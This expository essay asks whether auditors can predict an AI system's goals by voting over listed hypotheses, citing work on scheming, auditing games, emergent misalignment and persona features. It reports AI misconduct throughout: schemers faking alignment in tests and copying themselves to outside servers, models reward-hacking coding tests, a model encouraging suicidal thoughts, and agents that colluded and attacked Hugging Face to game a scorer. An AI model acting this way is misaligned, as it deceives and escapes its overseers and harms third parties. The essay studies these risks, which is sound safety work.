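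Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. If every action carried that much risk, 93% of episodes would end in an explosion within 25 rounds. Limiting the risk of each action limits the total risk only if the number of actions is also limited.

The learner may also misunderstand what counts as harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, so their relative weights never change. With a small enough α, both stay in the set, so the guardrail could block a first attempt to tamper with the sensors if tampering is harm under the true theory.

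### Learning from similar situations

Christiano's example needs so many queries because the learner can't use the human's answer about one decision to tell which later decision is dangerous. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let the learner apply what it learns from a mentor to similar situations. The learner acts in an environment with infinitely many possible states, where some errors are permanent.

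Under standard assumptions from online learning, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which both the number of queries and the regret, a measure of lost reward, grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If the number of queries grew like the square root of the number of rounds, for example, the learner would ask 1,000 times in a million rounds, or once per thousand, and a million times in a trillion rounds, or once per million. Plaut and colleagues suggest that this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

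Unlike a mistake bound, this guarantee sets no fixed limit on the total number of queries, which can keep growing for as long as the system runs, but people have to answer a smaller and smaller share of the questions. The guarantee also depends on similar situations calling for similar behaviour. Experience elsewhere helps least against a harmful model that behaves well in every situation except one, however closely the others resemble that one.

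All these methods need someone who can answer correctly and in time. A lorry can wait at a bridge while its driver telephones an engineer, but a car at speed can't wait for its owner to reply. Christiano raised the same problem on a larger scale, asking what would happen if all well-behaved AI systems stopped for instructions at once. Kosoy's answer was to start with a single AI project, which would work out how to organize the rest.

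## Can an AI's possible goals be listed?

An auditor can predict what an AI system will do by taking a majority vote over candidate goals, without considering every function its network can compute. If there are a million candidates and one of them is correct, the auditor will make at most 19 wrong forecasts.

The auditor can make the list far longer by building each goal from parts. Suppose a goal consists of the weights that a system gives to 50 considerations, such as honesty, the user's wishes and the developer's profits, and each weight has 10 possible values. There are 10^50 such goals, but 50 × log2 10 is about 166, so the vote makes at most 166 mistakes. With 1,000 possible values for each weight, the limit is only 498.

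A system might also pursue one goal when some condition holds and another otherwise. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, calls this an if-else compromise. One of his examples is a company that maximizes profit but would switch to disaster relief if people around it were begging for help. With a million goals and a million conditions, there are 10^18 such combinations, and the limit is 59 mistakes.

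Developers often write specifications for how they want a system to behave, and Kokotajlo considers ones as long as a thousand pages. At 3,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character, that is 24 million bits. Even if every possible document of that length were a separate candidate, the limit would be 24 million mistakes, slightly less than the 26 million preference labels that Liu and colleagues used to train their reward models.

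| Candidates | Number | Mistakes at most |
|---|---|---|
| Separate goals | 10^6 | 19 |
| One goal under a condition, another otherwise | 10^18 | 59 |
| 10 possible weights for each of 50 considerations | 10^50 | 166 |
| A separate choice of goal in each of 1,000 contexts | 10^6000 | 19,931 |
| All documents of a thousand pages | 2^(24 million) | 24 million |

The number of goals is therefore rarely the obstacle when the auditor can tolerate some mistakes. If the auditor must avoid every mistake, the number of queries may grow in proportion to the number of goals instead of its logarithm. The limit on mistakes also becomes large if knowing a system's goal in one context doesn't help the auditor predict its goal in the next, because each context can then add as many as 20 mistakes.

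### What the proposed lists were for

Researchers have proposed several lists of possible goals, mainly to discuss which kinds of system training might produce. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares training a very capable model to hiring someone more capable than oneself, and distinguishes three types of model. Saints want to do what people really want, sycophants want people to say they have done well, and schemers perform well in training so that they can pursue their own goals later. *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us* summarizes Cotra's concern that all three types produce the same output in training but may behave very differently after deployment.

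Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses a finer classification to estimate how likely training is to produce a schemer. It has four classes:

- Training saints pursue the goal that the training process rewards.
- Reward-on-the-episode seekers want the reward itself, within the period over which training gives them an incentive to plan.
- Schemers also aim for reward, but as a way to gain power later for themselves or other AI systems.
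- Misgeneralized non-training-gamers pursue some other goal that happened to produce good results in training.

Kokotajlo listed possible goals for Agent-3, a fictional future AI system, partly to choose which goal it would have in a published scenario. Agent-3 might follow its written specification, its developers' intentions or a distorted version of either. It might seek reward, or things that went along with reward in training, such as knowledge or resources. The list ends with a catch-all category, "other goals".

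In 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, an account of how training selects among motivations. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that telling motivations apart matters because systems that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, start from characters instead of goals. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, from the text it trains on. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that response. Training on the example raises the probability of characters who would probably respond that way and lowers the probability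 of the others. This resembles a weighted vote over personas, although Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't quite support treating all later training this way.

### Categories and hypotheses

Carlsmith's four classes and Cotra's three types are categories, but the theorem needs hypotheses that each give an answer on every input. The bounds it would give, at most two mistakes for a vote over Carlsmith's classes and at most one for a vote over Cotra's types, are therefore unreliable. For example, knowing that a system is a schemer explains why it behaves well in training, but we can't predict from this what it will do next.

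One schemer might want to manufacture paperclips and another to keep itself running. If both get a chance to copy themselves to an outside server, either might take it or wait for a better one. Carlsmith discusses several factors that affect whether scheming is worthwhile, including the chance of a successful escape, how ambitious the system is and how far into the future its goals extend. A wrong forecast can rule out a particular combination of these factors without ruling out schemers in general.

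Categories can still help organize a list. An auditor could divide the prior weight equally among the four classes, and then equally among a million specific goals in each. That gives four million hypotheses and a limit of 21 mistakes.

The logarithmic mistake bound holds only if the list contains the true goal and every goal on it predicts behaviour. The auditor can learn something before deployment only if the goals also predict different behaviour on inputs the auditor can test.

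### Is the true goal on the list?

Kokotajlo's catch-all category covers goals such as those a system might absorb from science fiction or reach by moral reasoning. He and two colleagues estimated the probability that such goals would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour at 50%, 90% and 50%. An "other" category makes a list complete, but a vote can't include it because it makes no predictions.

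If the persona selection model is right, it could shorten the search, because dangerous behaviour would come from traits familiar from human writing, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Marks and colleagues say that this "constrains the hypothesis space", but they are unsure how much of a system's behaviour personas explain. On one extreme view, the language model is only a simulator and all goals belong to the characters. On the other, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to achieve them.

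They also describe possibilities in between. A system trained to keep users engaged might learn to search for whichever character holds a particular user's attention. It would then pursue engagement, a goal missing from any list of its characters' goals. Or the model might be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt, which the Assistant's present intentions would not reveal.

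Goals may also change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect an AI's motivations. Carlsmith writes that a schemer's goal might drift during training, because many different goals would lead it to behave the same way. The theorem covers such changes only if a hypothesis on the list describes them, for example "pursue A until the system has thought about its situation, then pursue B".

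If the list is incomplete, the auditor may eventually find out, but only after making enough wrong forecasts to rule out every candidate. With a million candidates, that takes at most 20 mistakes, so the 20th wrong forecast proves that the true goal was missing or that someone worked out its predictions incorrectly.

### From a goal to a prediction

A system's behavior depends on its beliefs and abilities as well as its goal. A system whose goal is to protect a user's files may delete one because it wrongly believes a backup exists. An auditor who assumed the system's beliefs were correct would take the deletion as proof of a different goal and remove the true goal from the list.

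Marks and colleagues give examples of mistakes that probably reflect limited ability. Some language models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". An auditor whose hypotheses all assumed perfect arithmetic would have to conclude from such mistakes that the system wanted to mislead its user.

Each hypothesis therefore has to combine a goal with a set of beliefs and a set of abilities. Because the limit on mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, a million options for each of the three give a limit of 59 mistakes. But a language model has a vast number of beliefs. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for stored facts, a network with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of facts. The auditor has to guess which few beliefs matter for the forecasts, and if the guess is bad, hypotheses with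 the true goal will sometimes make wrong predictions.

The error-tolerant vote from Daniely and colleagues' proof can deal with such errors. Suppose the auditor has the list of 10^50 goals and makes a million forecasts, and the true goal gives the wrong prediction in 1% of them. The limit is then

3 × (10,000 + 166), or about 30,500 mistakes.

The length of the list accounts for about 500 of these. The rest come from the difficulty of working out what the true goal implies.

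Goals stated in ordinary language also need interpretation. Kokotajlo asks whether an instruction to "always be honest" permits a lie that prevents harm, or a statement that is literally true but misleading. Twenty such yes-or-no questions would give about a million readings of one goal and add 20 mistakes to the limit, but the auditor would still have to think of the questions.

Finding an objective inside the system may help less than one would expect. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a post on their AI Optimists blog, Belrose and Pope (2024) imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one that seems least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might select one that exploits a flaw in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning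 the operating room and never operate. An auditor who knew only that the system's objective was to avoid lawsuits would not predict this.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour. Researchers represent the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and usually assume that the agent tries to maximize its total reward.

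In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described all the reward functions that make a given pattern of behaviour optimal. There are usually many, and they always include a reward of zero for everything, which makes every action equally good. That reward function can't be used as a hypothesis in a vote, because it doesn't favour any action over another.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann consider agents that don't always act in their own interest. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. A chess player who keeps losing may be trying to win and failing, or trying to lose and succeeding. More generally, a planner that maximizes a reward R produces the same behaviour as a planner that minimizes −R.

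They also showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the shortest description of the behaviour has K bits. Any planner and reward function that explain the behaviour must together take up at least nearly K bits, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. But an empty explanation, in which the agent is perfectly rational and is rewarded for doing exactly what it does, needs at most slightly more than K bits. A simplicity prior therefore can't rule out the empty explanation, so the auditor has to make some assumption about how the agent plans.

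An auditor who only wants to predict the same agent's behaviour can ignore these ambiguities. Both explanations of the losing chess player predict the same moves, so they count as one function in the hypothesis class. The ambiguities do matter if someone improves the player's planning, because only a player who wants to win would then start winning. Developers face the same problem when they give a more capable system the goals of an older one.

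In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) systematically worked out which changes to a reward function a given type of data can't detect, and which of those changes matter for the reward function's intended use. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change the best course of action.

Potential shaping is another harmless change. Give every state s a number Φ(s), and add

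γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Over a long run, all the added terms cancel except −Φ of the starting state. Every course of action from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the agent's best choices stay the same in any environment.

Other changes to a reward function leave an agent's behavior the same only until the environment changes. Suppose a risky action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, and the alternative is a safe action with a reward of 5. One reward function gives 10 for either outcome. Another gives 20 for X and 0 for Y. Both make the risky action worth 10 on average, so an agent with either reward function chooses it. If the probability of Y rises to 90%, the risky action is still worth 10 under the first reward function but only 2 under the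 second. The second agent now chooses the safe action, although no amount of data from the original environment could have distinguished it from the first.

### Goals that agree on every test

Kokotajlo gives an example from an experiment with a small neural network that learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right area. Three goals fit this training equally well:

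- go to the cheese
- go to the top right corner, and then to the cheese
- go to the cheese if it is in the top right corner, and otherwise avoid it

A million more training mazes of the same kind would have left all three goals in the version space. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network walked past it towards the corner, which ruled out the goal of simply going to the cheese.

Belrose and Pope discuss a similar question that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about frogs. A frog that snaps at flies might be aiming at flies or at small black dots. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which it was aiming at, and that natural selection could not settle it. Belrose and Pope reply that real goals are never that precise, and that it is enough for a system to behave correctly in every situation it is likely to encounter. They add that a difference in goals has no practical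 consequences if it never changes behaviour. An auditor can treat the two descriptions as equivalent until someone shows the frog a black dot that isn't a fly.

An AI system may meet its first such black dot after deployment. A real opportunity to take power would best distinguish a schemer from a saint, but nobody can safely offer one. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Researchers can stage a false opportunity, but this helps only if the system can't tell it from a real one, because, as Carlsmith notes, schemers pretend to be aligned in tests designed to reveal their motives.

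Many schemers would also be impossible to tell apart. If a thousand different goals would all lead a system to seek high reward in training, no training example can show which one it has. This is sometimes harmless, since an auditor who only wants to know whether the system would seize power doesn't need to know whether it would then make paperclips or stamps. It still matters whether the system is a schemer or a saint, but ordinary training examples may not reveal that either.

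### How likely is each goal?

When several goals fit all the evidence so far, the auditor has to rely on a prior, and published priors differ widely. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* estimates a probability of about 25% that training a capable, goal-directed model with standard methods would produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* puts it at perhaps 0.1% or less.

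*Counting arguments in AI safety* describes a form of argument in which, if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. According to what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, training is more likely to produce a schemer because almost any long-term goal could lead a system to scheme, whereas only a few goals would make it perform well without scheming.

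Carlsmith has doubts about this version because it treats all goals that perform well as equally likely. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If every restaurant is equally likely, the odds are ten to one that Bob ate Chinese food. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, and someone who knows nothing about his taste might consider the two cuisines equally likely. Carlsmith relies instead on a "hazy" counting argument, in which the variety of goals that lead to scheming is a reason to take the possibility seriously but doesn't determine its probability.

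Belrose and Pope argue that the same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to memorize their training data and fail on everything else. They use an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, which gives 19,999^(100 million) possible functions. A majority vote over all of them could get every problem wrong once, for a total of 100 million mistakes, and the 992 examples would reduce that limit by only 992. If all the functions that fit the examples were equally likely, a network would solve about one new problem in 20,000, but real networks do much better.

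Networks that fail in this way exist. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers to fit their training data and fail on other data. These classifiers achieved almost perfect training accuracy but less than 53% on test data, where guessing would give 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached 98.5% on test data, even though the bad networks were often close to them.

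This evidence rules out a uniform prior over functions, but it doesn't show that training avoids schemers. A schemer may be highly capable in new situations, unlike a network that has memorized its examples, and use that capability for the wrong goal.

Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who splits "make paperclips" into a thousand goals, one for each size of paperclip, adds 999 schemers to the count without learning anything about training. One proposed remedy is to assign equal probabilities only to things that explain everything else. That would justify counting goals if a system had a separate component for its goal, which the rest of the system served. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce such a component, because a system that specializes in its task needs fewer resources. In their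 view, a goal is a convenient summary of many learned habits. If those habits differ between contexts, a list of goals is also less useful, as the table at the start of this section suggests.

A commenter on their post defends counting by combining it with simplicity. Suppose the part of a program that makes it scheme takes 300 bits, and any 50-bit goal will do. There are 2^50 such programs, each with a prior weight of 2^-350, so their total weight is 2^-300. The number of possible goals exactly offsets the 50 bits needed to specify each one. The prior then favors schemers only if 300 bits is fewer than a well-behaved system needs for its intended goal.

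Carlsmith doubts that schemers gain much from having simpler goals. Schemers and saints both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer can be simpler only in how it uses those concepts. It also has to work out how to gain power and when to act, and Carlsmith guesses that this extra work outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape.

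Pretraining may also shift the prior towards the intended goals. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that models that learn human concepts early, such as helpfulness and honesty, are more likely to develop motives based on them. It acknowledges that a model can understand these concepts without caring about them.

Carlsmith uses an invented ratio to show how quickly evidence from training could outweigh the greater number of schemer-like goals. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for each non-schemer goal, and each step of training can at least halve the number of goals that remain. A hundred extra steps would then be enough to overcome the ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. But a step can remove schemers only if something in training counts against them. If schemers give the same answers as a model with the intended goals,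 correcting wrong answers does not count against them. Their disadvantage has to come from elsewhere, such as the extra reasoning that scheming requires. Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under more time pressure.

The ratio of 2^100 also shows when the choice of prior matters. If all these goals are equally likely, a weighted vote makes at most 100 mistakes when the system is not a schemer. If schemers and non-schemers each start with half the weight, the limit falls to one. An auditor who can make 100 harmless mistakes in tests could use either prior. But someone who must decide whether to deploy the system before any such tests would put the chance that it is not a schemer at less than one in 10^30 under the first prior and at one half under the second.

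## What have experiments found about the goals and behaviours of real models?

It is hard to tell how often auditors correctly identify the goals of a deployed system, because nobody has a record of the true goals to check against. Researchers avoid this problem by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking someone else to find it.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game with a model that exploited flaws in its reward and had learned to conceal this. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Such games are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again.

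Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with a language model. They built 56 targets for it from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, with four targets for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to withhold information from users who might harm animals. Another is to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and a third is to favour Russia's interests subtly in policy discussions. Half of the targets learned their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained every target not to confess, using one of two methods.

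The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a target until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour. Each set of tools had 16 runs on every target, or 896 in all.

| Tools in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
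| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A helper model that writes the start of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that gets the target to continue plain text | 58.0% |

The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on targets that had learned from documents. The hardest targets had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. On these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%.

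### Why four questions were not enough

Four yes-or-no answers can form 16 patterns, enough to tell 14 behaviours apart. Yet with chat alone, the investigator wrote 25,000 tokens per run and failed in almost two thirds of runs.

One reason is that it didn't have the list of 14 behaviours. If it had, it could have picked ten at random, without asking the target anything, and succeeded 71% of the time, which is better than it did with any of the tools.

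Even with the list, four questions would be enough only if each split the remaining behaviours roughly in half. A request for feedback from an Anthropic researcher may expose the model that favours Anthropic, but most of the other 13 would probably respond much as usual. In this way the behaviours resemble singletons. An auditor who tests for them one at a time may need 13 tests, or more if a model shows its behaviour only some of the time.

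The bound for singletons is only one mistake, but in the online protocol someone else supplies the input that reveals the answer. The bound doesn't include the work of finding that input, which was most of the investigator's task.

A hint about where to look helped a great deal. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Some of the active features concerned AI governance, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Two of the helper-model tools raised the figure to 15 runs.

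Evidence didn't always lead the investigator to the right hypothesis. Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers its tests expected. The autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A third target became more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. The investigator read summaries that described this directly but mistook it for sycophancy. The halving algorithm only checks hypotheses against the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that this is easy, and that it is hard to generate the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities.

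Real systems may be harder to audit than these fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on one behaviour changes a small part of a model's internal activity, whereas a goal that emerged over all of training might be spread more widely. More capable investigators could reduce this added difficulty.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

If behaviours came in a few broad types, an auditor would need a much shorter list. Emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in 2025, is some evidence that they do. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, language models sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect was strongest in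 GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

The 6,000 examples fit both a narrow hypothesis, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly". No programming example can distinguish the two, so the model's behaviour outside programming depends on which one training favours.

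In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same pattern outside code. They generated 6,000 requests in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

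They then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. From the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, they selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was typically active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

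Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation that resembles the persona selection model. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens characters who would give it, and because those characters also do other bad things, the model becomes worse in general. Broad misbehaviour would then have a very short description. If the learner already has the network and the autoencoder, picking one feature out of 2.1 million takes 21 bits, plus a few more to specify how strongly to activate it.

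Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment in a reasoning model, o3-mini, although each reward carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that misalignment is "easy to specify". The change was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, almost none of the misalignment from insecure code remained, and the same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5%.

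The toxic persona feature also gave early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. An auditor watching the feature could have noticed the change before the first bad answer. But the auditor would have had to know which of the 2.1 million features to watch, and Wang and colleagues found it by starting from misbehaviour they already knew about.

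### Are a few directions enough?

A network's activations are the numbers its neurons produce as it processes a text. Researchers can treat these numbers as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a trait such as recklessness may correspond to a direction. They find the direction by averaging the activations on answers that show the trait and subtracting the average on answers that don't. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this method, known as persona vectors, needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Adding the resulting vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

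Nadaf used a similar method to test whether bad behaviour in different fields shares the same directions. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an unmodified model with 14 billion parameters, the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as carefully cautious. For each of four fields, Nadaf kept the four directions, in a space of 5,120 dimensions, that best captured the difference between the two cases. The sets from different fields had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0.0008.

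These directions also affected behaviour. When Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run on bad data, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. When Nadaf added the shared directions to the unmodified model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

That is strong evidence for one model, but it comes from a single-author preprint, and removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Nadaf's fine-tuning runs also did not reproduce the original contrast. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the same code in an educational setting.

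The size of the update also seems to matter. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) varied the width of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, in Qwen2.5 models. Broad misalignment fell close to zero as width grew from 1 to 64, and full fine-tuning produced none. One interpretation in the paper is that a small adapter can't hold a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it activates a bad character the model has already learned, whereas a larger update has room to describe the narrow behaviour by itself. If so, training favours the broad hypothesis when bits are scarce, and experiments with small adapters may overstate how much of a model's behaviour depends on a few directions.

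One direction doesn't fully explain even emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No single feature reproduced the pattern of any fine-tuned model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied two artificial worlds in which the experimenter controls small differences between tasks. In one, pushing the activations along a single direction cut the share of aligned outputs from 96% to 23%. In the other, where misalignment covered a wider range of tasks, the share fell only from 76% to 54%. In both, pushing a misaligned model's activations back along the direction only partly repaired the model.

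In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a much larger set of characters by instructing three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recording the average activations for each. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variance between roles. The direction that accounted for the most variance ran from fantastical characters to ones that resemble the helpful assistant.

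If a character's position on 19 directions, with ten levels for each, determined what the model does, an auditor who took a majority vote over all the combinations would make at most 63 mistakes. With 4 directions, the limit would be 13. But the measurements don't support that assumption. The directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in the models' activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the responses.

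A high share of the variance would not be enough either. Variance weights each behaviour by how often it occurs and how much it changes the activations. A model that behaves normally except in one conversation in a million could have almost the same variance as one that always behaves normally, but they are different functions for the purposes of the mistake bound.

A character may also change during a conversation. Lu and colleagues found that requests for help with code or other bounded tasks kept the models close to the assistant character, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature made them drift. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range along the main direction reduced such responses. An auditor who had tested the model only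 on coding would have identified the character correctly but still mispredicted the later part of that conversation.

### Inferring a reward from a model's text

An auditor can try to infer a reward function instead of choosing among characters. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, did this with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which produces a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single best guess. They trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing the trained model's continuations with the original model's.

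Their method represents each text by a list of numbers φ, taken from the language model, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, θ·φ. The probability that the trained model's text is better than the original's is

1 / (1 + e^(−α × θ·(φ₁ − φ₂))),

where φ₁ represents the trained model's text, φ₂ the original's, and α is a fixed constant. If the two texts have equal rewards, the probability is 1/2, and it approaches 1 as the first text pulls ahead. The method starts with a broad distribution over the weights θ and narrows it as the comparisons come in.

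Splitting the data into five rounds, each starting from the result of the previous one, left much less uncertainty than using a single round. For a model with a billion parameters, the log-determinant, which measures how widely the distribution spreads, was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five. If these are natural logarithms, the plausible region shrank by a factor of e^350, or about 506 halvings. But the inferred reward ranked nearly the same share of pairs correctly, 76% with one round and 75% with five.

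Hundreds of halvings made no difference to this test. The auditor was ruling out reward functions that ranked most of the pairs the same way. Some of the wrong rankings are probably unavoidable, because the trained model does not always write the less toxic text. Uncertainty about whether a single text counted as toxic also remained high, falling only from about 0.64 to 0.57 on a scale where a coin toss is 0.69. Bou and colleagues attribute most of this to borderline texts rather than to doubt about the reward.

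The extra certainty did matter when the researchers used the inferred rewards to train new models. A model trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds stayed fluent, and their toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. Reward functions that look alike on a fixed set of texts can therefore lead to very different behaviour once a model optimizes them.

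The distribution also gives an auditor some idea of when to distrust it. Uncertainty about the reward rose with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. An auditor could use this uncertainty to decide when to ask instead of predicting, as in the protocols that allow no mistakes.

These results all came from a class of simple weighted sums, and the experimenters knew the true reward. A distribution can narrow around a wrong answer if the class doesn't contain the right one. Bou and colleagues could check for this by comparing their results with the toxicity classifier, but an auditor of a deployed system would have nothing to compare with.

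### Errors that follow no goal

A vote over goals assumes that behaviour is consistent enough for some goal to predict it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models are when they go wrong. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the average response is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the responses differ from each other. The share of error due to variance is the model's incoherence. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that answers 3 half the time and 5 the other half has a bias of 4 and a variance of 1, so its incoherence is 1/(4² + 1), or about 6%. A model that alternates between −4 and 4 has no bias and an incoherence of 100%. The first model's errors could reflect a wrong goal, but no fixed goal explains the second model's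 errors.

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this measure suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Long attempts were more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, with similar accuracy, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the result. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than small ones on easy questions and equally or less coherent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

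They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, even the best hypothesis in a vote over goals would often make wrong predictions, and adding more goals to the list wouldn't help.

The experiments' implications for goals are less clear. A student who guesses at a hard physics question also gives different answers on different days, but those differences are little evidence of what the student wants. Similarly, a system could give erratic answers to science questions and still take every chance to avoid being shut down. The measure compares responses with a correct answer, so it applies best to tests of ability. On open-ended safety questions, which have no single correct answer, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the responses varied.

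### What the Hugging Face agents were after

An incident in July 2026 shows a more consistent kind of failure. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and why.

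Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judge that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. They base this on the agents' written reasoning and messages. OpenAI's own investigation was still going on at the time.

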